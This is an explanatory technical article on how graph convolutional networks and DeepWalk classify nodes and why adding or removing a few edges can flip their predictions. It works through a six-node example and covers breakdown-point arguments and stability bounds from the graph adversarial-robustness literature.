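# Why graph convolutional networks and DeepWalk misclassify nodes when a few edges change

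## How a GCN and DeepWalk classify nodes

A graph consists of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. Scientific papers and the citations between them form a graph, and so do people and their friendships. Node classification is the task of predicting the classes of the remaining nodes when only a few are known. In a citation graph, for example, the class of a paper could be its topic, such as neural networks or probabilistic models. Graph convolutional networks (GCNs) and DeepWalk are two well-known methods for this task. Both predict a node's class largely from its neighbourhood, so adding or removing edges can change the prediction even if the node's own contents stay the same, as Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018).

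Three questions are easy to confuse: whether an attacker can change a node's prediction at all, how many edges the attacker must change, and whether the new prediction is a mistake, given that the node is now in a different graph. The answers depend on how each method uses edges to predict a class.

### Nodes, features and homophily

In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and a node's class is the paper's field. The adjacency matrix $A$ has an entry $A_{uv}$ for each pair of nodes, which is 1 if an edge joins $u$ and $v$ and 0 if not. The degree $d_u$ is the number of edges at $u$. Citations have a direction, but researchers usually ignore it, so $A$ is symmetric and adding one edge changes two of its entries. Each paper also has a feature vector, typically with one entry for every word in a fixed dictionary, which is 1 if the paper contains the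 word and 0 if it doesn't. These vectors are the rows of the matrix $X$.

In the usual setting, called transductive, the model trains on a graph that already includes the test nodes, with their edges and features but not their labels. Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the GCN in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* and trained it on the labels of 20 papers per class and the feature vectors of every paper in the graph. In the inductive setting, the model has to label nodes that were absent during training.

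The transductive setting is the most common partly because a benchmark is typically one large graph with labels for a few nodes, and removing the test nodes would also remove edges that the training nodes rely on. DeepWalk requires this setting because it learns a separate vector for each node and has none for a node added after training. For that reason, *Robust Graph Embedding with Noisy Link Weights* (2019) excludes DeepWalk from a test on unseen nodes.

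Neighbours help with classification because of homophily, the tendency of joined nodes to share a class. Papers mostly cite papers in their own field. The common measure, which *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines as the edge homophily ratio, is the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same class:

$$h = \frac{|\{(u,v)\in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|}$$

Here $E$ is the set of edges and $y_u$ is the class of $u$. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) records a convention that a graph with $h$ of 0.5 or more counts as highly homophilous. This cut-off is loose because the $h$ that random edges produce depends on the number of classes. It is about 0.5 for two classes of equal size and about 0.14 for seven. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) concludes that the common homophily measures can't be used to compare datasets. It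 recommends adjusted homophily, which corrects for the share of same-class edges expected by chance. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) therefore reports both $h$ and adjusted homophily.

A single homophily figure for the whole graph also hides how much nodes differ, and an attacker may care about only one node. A node's local homophily is the fraction of its edges that lead to nodes of its own class, and *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes that it varies widely within many real graphs. In some graphs, nodes tend to connect to nodes of other classes. Fraudsters, for example, rarely connect to other fraudsters.

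### A six-node example

A small example graph has a target node $t$, three blue nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$, and two red nodes $r$ and $s$. Its five edges are $t$–$a$, $a$–$b$, $a$–$c$, $b$–$c$ and $r$–$s$. Each node has one feature, which is +1 for a blue node, −1 for a red node and 0 for $t$.

Node $t$ is recorded as blue, but its feature doesn't indicate its class, so a method must use the edges to predict it. The degrees are 1 for $t$, 3 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and $c$, and 1 for $r$ and $s$. Every edge joins two nodes of the same class, so $h = 1$, and no path connects the red pair to the rest of the graph.

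### The graph convolutional network

A GCN layer replaces each node's vector by a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours and then applies learned weights. This makes it one case of message passing, the general scheme in which nodes update their vectors from those of their neighbours. For a single node $u$ the rule is

$$h_u^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{v \in N(u)\cup\{u\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}\; h_v^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right)$$

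where $h_u^{(l)}$ is the vector of $u$ at layer $l$, $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours, and the first vector $h_u^{(0)}$ is just the node's features.

The sum includes $u$ itself because Kipf and Welling first give every node a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself. Without it, the sum would leave out the node's own features. The self-loop counts towards the degree, so $\tilde d_u = d_u + 1$.

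The GCN weights the edge between $u$ and $v$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$. In the example, $\tilde d_t = 2$ and $\tilde d_a = 4$, so $a$ enters the sum for $t$ with weight $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.354, and $t$ enters its own sum with weight 1/2. A neighbour with many edges counts for less than one with few. A node's own features also count for less as its degree grows, and their weight is 1/6 when the node has five edges. Kipf and Welling list the equal treatment of self-loops and ordinary edges among their limiting assumptions.

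The model learns only the matrix $W^{(l)}$, which is the same for every node. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The edge weights depend only on the node degrees and stay fixed during training, so a plain GCN cannot learn to give less weight to a less reliable edge.

The standard model stacks two such layers. Write $\hat A$ for the table of all the edge weights, self-loops included, and the whole thing fits on a line:

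$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

The second layer produces one score per class for each node. The softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and $Z_{uc}$ is the predicted probability that node $u$ has class $c$. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ by gradient descent to raise the log-probability of the correct class, summed over the labelled nodes only. Unlabelled nodes still affect training because their features are included in the sums computed for labelled nodes. For the citation networks, Kipf and Welling used 16 hidden units and at most 200 passes over the data.

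A two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends only on nodes up to two edges away. The learned matrices act on each node's vector separately, ReLU acts on each number separately, and the softmax acts on one node's scores at a time. Only multiplication by $\hat A$ moves information between nodes, and each of the model's two multiplications moves it across one edge. Self-loops let information stay at a node for a step, so the node itself and its immediate neighbors also affect the prediction.

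The example shows the result once ReLU and the learned weights are out of the way. The weight of each node's feature in the total for $t$ is then the corresponding entry of $\hat A^2$:

| Node | Weight in the total for $t$ | Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0.265 | +1 | +0.265 |
| $b$ | 0.102 | +1 | +0.102 |
| $c$ | 0.102 | +1 | +0.102 |
| $r$, $s$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |

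The total is 0.469. Reading a positive total as blue and a negative one as red, the prediction for $t$ is blue.

The limit of exactly two hops holds for features, but the degree of a node two hops away also counts edges that lead further out. Adding an edge between $b$ and $r$ raises the degree of $b$, which slightly lowers its weight in the total for $t$, even though $t$ still receives nothing from $r$, now three hops away. Training is a bigger exception, because the learned matrices depend on labelled nodes all over the graph. If the model is retrained on a changed graph, an edge at any distance can change the prediction for $t$.

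"Convolution" is a term from signal processing. On a graph, it means a filter that acts on the eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, $I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ holds the degrees on its diagonal. Computing with all the eigenvectors is slow on a large graph. A polynomial of order $K$ in the Laplacian approximates the filter with less computation, and it depends only on nodes within $K$ steps. Kipf and Welling set $K = 1$ and merged the two remaining parameters into one, which left the operator $I + D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, so applying it repeatedly across layers can make numbers explode or vanish. To prevent this, they added the self-loops before normalising instead of adding $I$ afterwards, which also raised accuracy on the Cora citation network from 79.2% to 81.5%. The best results came with two or three layers, and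 plain GCNs with more than seven layers became hard to train.

Much of a GCN's accuracy comes from the edges. On the same Cora split, Kipf and Welling got 55.1% from a network with the same features and no graph, about 26 points below the GCN. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a one-layer network scored 53.1% without the graph and 70.8% with it, and a two-layer network scored 55.9% and 79.8%. Most of the gain therefore comes from a single round of summing over neighbours. The size of the gain also indicates how much influence an attacker has by controlling the edges.

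### DeepWalk

Unlike a GCN, DeepWalk (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) adapts a technique that learns word vectors from sentences. It treats nodes as words and random walks through the graph as sentences. The vector it learns for each node is called the node's embedding.

1. Sample walks. Start a fixed number of walks at every node (80 in their main experiments). At each step, move to a neighbour of the current node, chosen uniformly at random, and stop at a set length (40 in their tests of the settings).
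2. Slide a context window along each walk. The context of a node at some position is the $w$ nodes before it and the $w$ nodes after it, with $w = 10$.
3. Train the embeddings with skip-gram, the word-vector technique. Every node $v$ starts with a random vector $\Phi(v)$ of 128 numbers. Training adjusts the vectors so that each node's vector predicts the nodes in its context.
4. Fit a classifier. Take the finished embeddings of the labelled nodes and train a logistic regression on them, one yes-or-no model per class. Apply it to the embeddings of the other nodes.

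For the node $v_i$ at position $i$ of a walk, the quantity that step 3 makes small is

$$-\log \Pr\left(\{v_{i-w},\dots,v_{i-1},v_{i+1},\dots,v_{i+w}\} \mid \Phi(v_i)\right)$$

The order of the nodes within the window doesn't matter. Computing this probability directly would mean scoring every node in the graph at every update. Perozzi and colleagues avoid that with hierarchical softmax, which places the nodes at the leaves of a binary tree and predicts the path from the root to the correct leaf. For a graph of 2,810 nodes, that takes about 12 yes-or-no decisions instead of 2,810 scores.

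Nodes that often appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In the six-node graph, a walk from $t$ must first go to $a$, then moves to $t$, $b$ or $c$ with probability 1/3 each. A walk from $r$ can only alternate between $r$ and $s$. The blue nodes often share a window with $t$ and the red nodes never do, so a classifier trained on the blue and red embeddings will most likely label $t$ blue.

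DeepWalk uses no node features, such as the words in a paper or the ±1 features of the example. It also doesn't use the class labels until step 4, because Perozzi and colleagues wanted embeddings that could serve several classification tasks on the same network. All the classifier's information about a node therefore comes from the edges.

In Kipf and Welling's comparison, the GCN reached 81.5% accuracy on Cora and DeepWalk reached 67.2%, a figure they took from earlier work. They attribute DeepWalk's lower accuracy to its multi-step pipeline, which is difficult to optimise. DeepWalk also doesn't use the words in the documents, which surely contributes. Even so, DeepWalk was more accurate on Cora than a classifier that used only the words (67.2% against 55.1%). On Citeseer and Pubmed, the other two citation networks in the comparison, the words-only classifier was more accurate, with 46.5%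 against DeepWalk's 43.2% on Citeseer and 71.4% against 65.3% on Pubmed.

DeepWalk differs from the GCN in two more ways that matter for attacks. With a window of ten, nodes up to ten edges apart can count as context for each other, so DeepWalk's direct reach is much longer than two hops, although distant pairs appear together less often. Its starting vectors and walks are also random, so two runs on the same graph give different embeddings, and some of the shift in a prediction after an edge change is just noise from retraining. Under certain assumptions, training amounts to factorising a matrix that can be computed directly from $A$, without sampling walks. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) built the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* on this result.

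### The vocabulary of attacks

An attack that only adds or removes edges is a structural perturbation. It turns the adjacency matrix $A$ into a new one, $A'$. The budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of edge changes the attacker may make:

$$\sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

The condition $u<v$ makes each edge count once. Zügner and colleagues also allow changes to features and charge them to the same budget.

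A direct attack changes edges at the target node, for instance by adding $t$–$r$ in the example. An influencer attack changes only edges at other nodes, for instance by adding $a$–$r$, which puts a red node two hops from $t$. Zügner and colleagues have in mind a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change how a system classifies an account the fraudster doesn't control.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the model has been trained, and the model makes predictions on the changed graph with its weights fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. Poisoning is harder to plan because the attacker has to anticipate how each change will affect training. It is the natural case for DeepWalk, which learns its embeddings by training on the graph.

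Evasion attacks, which change the graph after training, fit awkwardly with the transductive setting, where the model has already seen the test nodes and their edges in the clean graph. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a test-time attack strictly belongs to the inductive setting, since the changed graph is in effect a new one. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that a defender who had the clean graph in training can achieve perfect robustness by remembering it. *EvA* (2025), which presents a newer attack, accordingly treats transductive results as giving a false sense of robustness. *AuditVotes* (2025), which presents a defence, keeps validation and test nodes out of the training graph. An ordinary GCN doesn't store a copy of the graph, so the problem affects claims that a defence works much more than evidence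 that an undefended model fails.

The classification margin measures how close a prediction is to flipping. For a target $t$ with correct class $c$ it is

$$m(t) = Z_{tc} - \max_{k \ne c} Z_{tk}$$

or in words, the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other class. If a model gives $t$ probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 0.5. If an attack shifts them to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the margin is −0.3. Below zero the model has the node wrong, which can happen on a clean graph too, since no classifier is perfect.

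"Correct" here means matching the class recorded for the node before any edges were changed. This definition relies on the node's true class staying the same when its neighbourhood changes. That assumption is reasonably safe when one edge in thirty changes, but less safe when a node with a single edge gains three more.

### The benchmark graphs

Much of the attack literature uses the same few graphs. Zügner and colleagues used three: Cora-ML and Citeseer, which are citation networks, and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs from around the 2004 US election. They kept only the largest connected component of each graph, which is the largest group of nodes in which a path joins every pair.

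| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Edges per node (mean degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 |

The last column is the average degree, which is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. It shows how large a change of "a few edges" is for a typical node. Five changed edges can replace the whole neighbourhood of a typical Citeseer paper, but they are less than a fifth of the links on a typical political blog. All three graphs are small and old, but *EvA* still reports results on Cora-ML.

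Some papers count each edge twice, once per direction, so edge counts from different papers aren't always directly comparable. Bojchevski and Günnemann list 15,962 edges for Cora-ML, which they call Cora, and 33,428 for PolBlogs, exactly double the figures above. They list 7,336 for Citeseer, half of which is 3,668, not 3,757, so the two versions of that graph differ slightly. They count each edge once when they give a budget as a percentage, so 250 changes on Cora-ML are 3.1% of 7,981 edges.

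The name Cora also refers to a different graph from Cora-ML, with 2,708 papers in seven classes and a dictionary of 1,433 words. Kipf and Welling measured their 81.5% on this graph, so that figure isn't a baseline for attacks on Cora-ML. Its reported edge count varies from 5,429 in Kipf and Welling to 5,278 in *Robust Graph Embedding with Noisy Link Weights*, and *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) found 32 duplicated papers among its nodes. Citeseer also has a larger version, with 3,327 papers and 4,732 edges.

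## Theory of how one edge changes a GCN's prediction

### The linearised GCN

ReLU makes a two-layer GCN awkward to analyse, because it sits between the two rounds of summing. Zügner and colleagues drop it. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores become

$$\hat A^2 X W$$

The softmax can go too, since it never changes which class has the highest score. For a target $t$ with correct class $c$ and a rival class $k$, the difference between the two scores is

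$$\sum_v [\hat A^2]_{tv}\,\Big((XW)_{vc} - (XW)_{vk}\Big)$$

The model classifies $t$ correctly as long as this is positive for every rival $k$. Each node $v$ adds the product of two factors to the sum. The part in large brackets measures how strongly the features of $v$ favour $c$ over $k$, regardless of the edges, while the weight $[\hat A^2]_{tv}$ depends only on the edges. If the model stays fixed, an attacker who can only change edges can therefore affect the prediction for $t$ only through row $t$ of $\hat A^2$. Retraining on the changed graph would also alter $W$, but Zügner and colleagues keep the $W$ of the clean graph while choosing which edges to change.

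Dropping ReLU seems to change accuracy very little. In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained both versions on Cora with 140 labelled papers. The ordinary GCN reached 80.1% accuracy and the linear one 80.3%. After they changed 1,000 edges using the most damaging of their three methods, the accuracies fell to 77.9% and 77.5%. The linear model is therefore a reasonable stand-in on average, but changing the same edge may not change the same node's predicted class in both models.

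### The two effects of a new edge

Written out, an entry of $\hat A^2$ is a sum over two-step routes from $t$ to $v$:

$$[\hat A^2]_{tv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t\,\tilde d_v}}\;\sum_k \frac{\tilde A_{tk}\,\tilde A_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with self-loops, so a route may stay in place for one of its steps. Each route is weighted by the inverse of the degree of its middle node $k$.

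Suppose an attacker adds an edge between $t$ and a node $r$ of another class that was previously out of range. The edge creates new routes from $t$ to $r$ and to each neighbour of $r$, which add those nodes' features to the total for $t$. It also raises $\tilde d_t$ and $\tilde d_r$ by one. Every entry in row $t$ is divided by a square root containing $\tilde d_t$, so every node that already contributed to $t$ now contributes less.

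Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, make a similar split for a single round of summing. They divide the total absolute change in one node's weights into three parts: the weights of deleted edges, the weights of added edges, and the changes in the weights of the edges that remain. The third part is easy to work out for a GCN layer. When $t$ gains an edge, each existing neighbour keeps a fraction $\sqrt{\tilde d_t/(\tilde d_t+1)}$ of its weight, which is 82% if $t$ had one edge before and 96% if it had ten. In the same two cases, the weight on the target's own features falls to 67% and 92% of its earlier value.

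The formula for $[\hat A^2]_{tv}$ also shows why an attacker can test an edge with little computation. Changing the edge between $m$ and $n$ alters two degrees and one pair of entries in $\tilde A$, so only the terms of the sum with $m$ or $n$ in the middle can change. To update an entry, the attacker multiplies it by the old square root, subtracts the old terms for $m$ and $n$, adds the new ones, and divides by the new square root. The work per entry does not depend on the size of the graph. Zügner and colleagues prove this and use it to score candidate edges in Nettack, their attack on single nodes. On Cora-ML, any one target has 2,809 possible edges, and without the update each would require recomputing row $t$ from scratch.

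### The six-node example with one edge added

In the example graph, $t$ starts with a single edge, to the blue node $a$. With $W = 1$, the score of $t$ is +0.469, the total calculated earlier, so the GCN classifies $t$ as blue.

Now add $t$–$r$. Counting self-loops, the degree of $t$ goes from 2 to 3 and so does the degree of $r$. In a single round of summing, $t$ now gives itself the weight 1/3, gives $a$ the weight $1/\sqrt{3\cdot4} = 0.289$ and gives $r$ the weight $1/\sqrt{3\cdot3} = 0.333$. Two rounds give these weights:

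- For $a$, there is a route through the self-loop of $t$ and another through the self-loop of $a$, so the weight is $0.289 \times (1/3 + 1/4) = 0.168$.
- For $b$ and $c$, the only route goes through $a$, which gives $0.289 \times 0.289 = 0.083$ each.
- For $r$, the two self-loop routes give $0.333 \times (1/3 + 1/3) = 0.222$.
- For $s$, the route goes through $r$, and $r$ gives $s$ the weight $1/\sqrt{3\cdot2} = 0.408$, so the result is $0.333 \times 0.408 = 0.136$.

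| Node | Weight before | Weight after | Feature | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0.375 | 0.306 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0.265 | 0.168 | +1 | +0.168 |
| $b$ | 0.102 | 0.083 | +1 | +0.083 |
| $c$ | 0.102 | 0.083 | +1 | +0.083 |
| $r$ | 0 | 0.222 | −1 | −0.222 |
| $s$ | 0 | 0.136 | −1 | −0.136 |

Before rounding, the blue nodes contribute +0.335 and the red nodes −0.358. The new score is −0.023, and $t$ flips to red.

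Neither effect alone would have flipped the prediction. Dilution lowers the score by 0.134, which by itself would have left it at +0.335. The foreign features add −0.358, which would have left the score at +0.111 if the blue nodes had kept their old weights. The foreign features account for nearly three quarters of the total change of 0.493.

The change in prediction also depends on the target having no evidence of its own. If the feature of $t$ were +1, like those of the other blue nodes, its score would start at 0.844 and the same edge would lower it to 0.282, which is still blue. Real papers contain words that give some evidence of their class, so most real targets are somewhere between these two cases.

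Other single changes to the same graph do less:

| Change | From blue nodes | From red nodes | Score of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.469 | 0 | +0.469 |
| Add $b$–$r$ | +0.456 | 0 | +0.456 |
| Add $a$–$r$ | +0.385 | −0.082 | +0.303 |
| Remove $t$–$a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add $t$–$r$ | +0.335 | −0.358 | −0.023 |

Adding $a$–$r$ is an influencer attack, and it has about a third of the effect of the direct attack because $a$ averages the red feature with the blue features of $a$, $b$ and $c$ before it reaches $t$. Adding $a$–$s$ as well lowers the score to 0.192, but this doesn't change $t$'s predicted class, even though every red node in the graph is now joined to $a$.

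Deleting $t$'s only edge removes all the evidence for blue but adds none for red, so the score stops at zero. A deletion can push a score past zero only if some evidence for the wrong class is already in range, and a strongly homophilous neighbourhood contains little of it. Insertions don't have this limit because the attacker can pick the new neighbour from the whole graph.

### Low-degree targets and low-degree neighbours

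Suppose $t$ also has edges to $b$ and $c$. The four nodes $t$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are then all joined to one another, so each has degree 4, counting its self-loop, and every weight among them is 1/4. Two rounds of summing again give each of the four a weight of 1/4 in the total for $t$, so the score is $3 \times 0.25 = 0.750$.

Adding $t$–$r$ raises the degree of $t$ from 4 to 5. In one round $t$ now gives itself 1/5, gives each blue neighbour $1/\sqrt{5\cdot4} = 0.224$ and gives $r$ $1/\sqrt{5\cdot3} = 0.258$. After two rounds:

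- Each blue neighbour has $0.224 \times (1/5 + 3/4) = 0.212$, or 0.637 for the three together.
- Node $r$ has $0.258 \times (1/5 + 1/3) = 0.138$.
- Node $s$ has $0.258 \times 0.408 = 0.105$.

The score is $0.637 - 0.243 = 0.394$. The edge that flipped the prediction for $t$ before now removes a little under half of the node's score. Joining $t$ to $s$ as well leaves a score of +0.169, so the attacker would run out of red nodes before flipping the prediction.

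The outcome differs because of the two extra edges, which gave $t$ more evidence initially and reduced both the dilution of that evidence and the weight of the new neighbor. A fixed budget of edge changes therefore has a much larger effect on a low-degree target.

The effect of a new edge also depends on the degree of the node at the other end, because a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few edges. If the target already has ten edges, a new neighbour with no other edges gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{12\cdot2}$, or 0.204, whereas an equal share among twelve inputs would be 0.083. An attacker who connects such a node to the target therefore gets about two and a half times the weight that a plain average would give.

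In the original example, suppose $r$ belonged to a fully connected group of five red nodes. The edge $t$–$r$ would then contribute −0.290 instead of −0.358, and $t$ would stay blue at +0.045. But if $r$ had four red neighbours with no other edges, the edge would contribute −0.390 and $t$ would turn red at −0.055. A high degree reduces the weight of $r$'s own features, but a two-layer model also uses the features of $r$'s neighbours, and low-degree red neighbours can more than make up the loss. Choosing a low-degree node as the new neighbour is a good rule of thumb for an attacker, who can check it for each edge with the linear model.

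### The breakdown-point argument

The calculations so far are about particular nodes. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) attribute the vulnerability to a general cause, the summing step. They use the breakdown point from robust statistics, which is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move a summary statistic arbitrarily far.

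Take a node that sums over $n$ inputs, counting itself, and let an attacker add $m$ more inputs with any values at all. The attacker controls a fraction $m/(n+m)$ of the result. In a weighted mean with positive weights, one input that goes to infinity takes the mean with it, so $m = 1$ is enough and the breakdown point is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

No summary can have a lower breakdown point. A median discards extreme values, so to move it arbitrarily far, the attacker has to add as many values as there were originally. That makes $m = n$ and the breakdown point 1/2. A trimmed mean, which drops a share $\alpha$ of the values at each end and averages the rest, falls in between, at roughly $\alpha$. These summaries act on each entry of the feature vectors separately, so Chen and colleagues can treat the inputs as single numbers.

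They use the same idea to explain two other observations. Deleting inputs can't move a mean arbitrarily far, which is consistent with insertions being stronger than deletions. In an influencer attack, an edge changed at a neighbour corrupts the neighbour's vector, which then corrupts the target's.

The breakdown-point argument assumes that an input can take any value, but an attacker who can only change edges has to choose among existing nodes, whose features in the citation graphs are zeros and ones. Chen and colleagues concede that no real node has an infinite value, but reply that a sufficiently different node is enough. As evidence, they report that a single edge changed the predicted class of about four in five nodes on Cora and Citeseer. This is good evidence that GCNs are fragile, but it doesn't establish whether the breakdown point is the reason.

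The bounded case is simple enough to work out. Let the $n$ original inputs have an average of $\mu$ in favour of the correct class, and let the most hostile node in the graph have the value $-B$. After the attacker adds $m$ such nodes, a plain average stands at

$$\frac{n\mu - mB}{n+m}$$

and it turns negative once $m > n\mu/B$. As a fraction of all inputs, the attacker needs more than $\mu/(\mu+B)$. Letting $B$ go to infinity sends this to zero, and then one edge is always enough, as in the breakdown-point argument. With finite $B$ the answer depends on how strong the honest evidence is compared with the strongest hostile evidence. If the original inputs all have the value $+B$, the attacker needs more than half, which is just as hard as dragging away a median. If they average a tenth of $B$, about 9% is enough. For a node with five inputs that means one edge, and for a node with twenty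 it means three.

Boundedness therefore makes degree matter again. Under the breakdown-point measure, one input is enough to cause breakdown however many edges the target has, and the fraction $1/(n+1)$ even makes high-degree nodes look less robust. But Chen and colleagues note that earlier work found high-degree nodes more robust.

Even with a breakdown point of 1/2, an attacker who controls fewer than half of the inputs can move the median enough to flip a prediction. The breakdown point only rules out arbitrarily large changes. For example, the median of +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1 is +1. If an attacker adds two more values of −1, the median becomes −1, although the attacker supplied only two of the seven inputs. The mean changes sign at the same point, because when every input is ±1, both the mean and the median take the sign of the majority. A median helps when a few inputs are much larger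 than the rest, or when the weights are very uneven.

In a GCN both can happen. A node's score is the sum of the learned weights for all its words, so the evidence for a class is far stronger in some papers than in others, and an attacker can search the whole graph for the strongest. The edge weights are also uneven and, as *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) points out, don't add up to 1, so the GCN computes a weighted sum rather than a weighted average. In the example, the weights in a single round at $t$ add up to 0.854 before the attack and 0.955 after it.

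Later work tries to extend the analysis of robust summaries from infinite to finite corruption. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) proposed the Soft Medoid, a smooth version of the medoid (the input closest to all the others). It has a breakdown point of 1/2 and an upper limit on how far an attacker can move it. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* later measured the error of several summaries under finite corruption. The Soft Medoid looked more robust by that measure than the Soft Median, a smooth version of the median, but their accuracies under attack did not match that ranking. The same paper states that the best possible breakdown point "does not prove adversarial robustness".

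The breakdown point correctly reflects that nothing in a GCN's summing step limits the influence of an extreme neighbour. The number of edges needed to flip a prediction depends on how extreme the available neighbours are, which is determined by the features and the learned weights.

### Worst-case bounds

Other theoretical work bounds how far the output can move for a general graph and a general change to it. It treats a layer as a filter, a matrix computed from the graph and applied to the features. The filter of one GCN layer is $\hat A$, and that of the linearised two-layer model is $\hat A^2$. Let $E$ be the difference between the filters of the changed and unchanged graphs. The spectral norm $\lVert E\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch any vector, so if the features are a single column $x$, the output moves by at most $\lVert E\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$.

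Kenlay and colleagues call a filter linearly stable if its change is at most a constant times the change in the underlying matrix. For a GCN layer the constant is 1 and for $\hat A^K$ it is $K$. The case of two layers takes one line:

$$\hat A'^2 - \hat A^2 = \hat A'(\hat A' - \hat A) + (\hat A' - \hat A)\hat A$$

Neither $\hat A$ nor $\hat A'$ can lengthen a vector, so the difference has a norm of at most $2\lVert \hat A' - \hat A\rVert$. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is at most its largest row sum of absolute values. Each row sum can be split into terms for deleted, added and reweighted edges.

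Kenlay and colleagues derive from this two conditions that together make a filter stable: the ends of the changed edges have high degree, and the changes aren't concentrated around any one node. This agrees with the worked example, where $t$ was easy to flip because of its low degree. However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so breaking them doesn't mean that a prediction will flip. Their formula in terms of degrees also assumes that no node near the change doubles its degree. In the example $t$ goes from one edge to two, so the formula doesn't cover nodes like $t$, which are the easiest to attack.

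The row-sum bound still applies to the example, but it is loose. Adding the edge $t$–$r$ gives $r$ the largest row sum, 0.592, which consists of 0.333 for the new edge, 0.167 for the drop in $r$'s own weight and 0.092 for the drop in the weight of $s$. The feature vector has length $\sqrt 5$, so the bound on the movement of all six scores together is $2 \times 0.592 \times \sqrt5 = 2.65$. The actual movement is 0.675, about a quarter of the bound.

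In the version where $t$ also has edges to $b$ and $c$, the bound drops only to 2.31. That is about three times $t$'s starting score of 0.750, so the bound can't rule out a flip, even though no flip happens. An upper bound proves that a prediction is safe only when it is smaller than the distance to a flip. Even a large bound can't show that a successful attack exists, because that requires finding an edge that flips the prediction.

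### Expected change

A worst-case bound assumes the most damaging features possible, but an attacker who can only change edges has to take the features as they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask how far the output moves on average over a distribution of features. Let $x$ be a random column of features, one number per node, and let $K$ be its second-moment matrix, whose entry $K_{uv}$ is the average of $x_u x_v$. It is positive if $u$ and $v$ tend to have features of the same sign. For a linear filter the average squared movement is then exactly

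$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E x\rVert^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(E K E^{\top})$$

The proof follows from expanding $\lVert Ex\rVert^2$ into a sum of products $x_u x_v$, each multiplied by an entry of $E^\top E$. Averaging replaces each product with $K_{uv}$, so the result depends on the feature distribution only through $K$. If the features are known and fixed, $K = xx^\top$ and the formula gives the exact squared movement, which in the example is $0.675^2$, or 0.456.

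The average squared movement can be far smaller than the worst case. If the filter is the plain adjacency matrix, adding one edge gives an $E$ with only two non-zero entries, and the worst-case squared movement for features of length 1 is 1. If the features point in a random direction, the average is $2/n$ for a graph of $n$ nodes, or 0.0007 for the 2,810 nodes of Cora-ML. The average is this small because random features are spread over the whole graph, while the worst case requires features that are non-zero only at the two nodes the edge joins. Zhang and colleagues conclude that worst-case analysis is overly conservative for changes of a few edges.

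An attacker can't choose the features but can see them when choosing an edge, so the relevant quantity is the effect of the most damaging edge for the actual $x$. Neither number quite measures this, and averaging over random features would hide it. The formula is still useful because it shows which edges to look for.

Their Proposition 1 spells this out for the plain adjacency filter. Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of changed edges, with $\sigma_{uv} = +1$ for an addition and −1 for a deletion. The average squared movement is

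$$\sum_{\{u,v\}\in\mathcal P}(K_{uu}+K_{vv}) \;+\; 2\sum_{\{u,v\},\{u,v'\}\in\mathcal P}\sigma_{uv}\,\sigma_{uv'}\,K_{vv'}$$

Each changed edge adds one term to the first sum. The second sum runs over pairs of changed edges that share a node $u$. It is positive when the attacker makes the same kind of change to two similar nodes $v$ and $v'$, or opposite kinds of change to two dissimilar ones.

In the example, adding both $t$–$r$ and $t$–$s$ changes the sum at $t$ by −2, whose square is 4. The formula gives the same total, because $r$ and $s$ both have −1 and $t$ has 0, so the first sum is 2 and the pair adds another 2. If $s$ had been blue, the pair would have contributed −2 and the two edges would have cancelled out. Deleting an edge to a blue neighbour and adding one to a red node also reinforce each other in the formula, since both changes push $t$ the same way. Zhang and colleagues point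 out that this gives a reason for DICE, an older attack rule that disconnects nodes within a community and connects nodes across communities.

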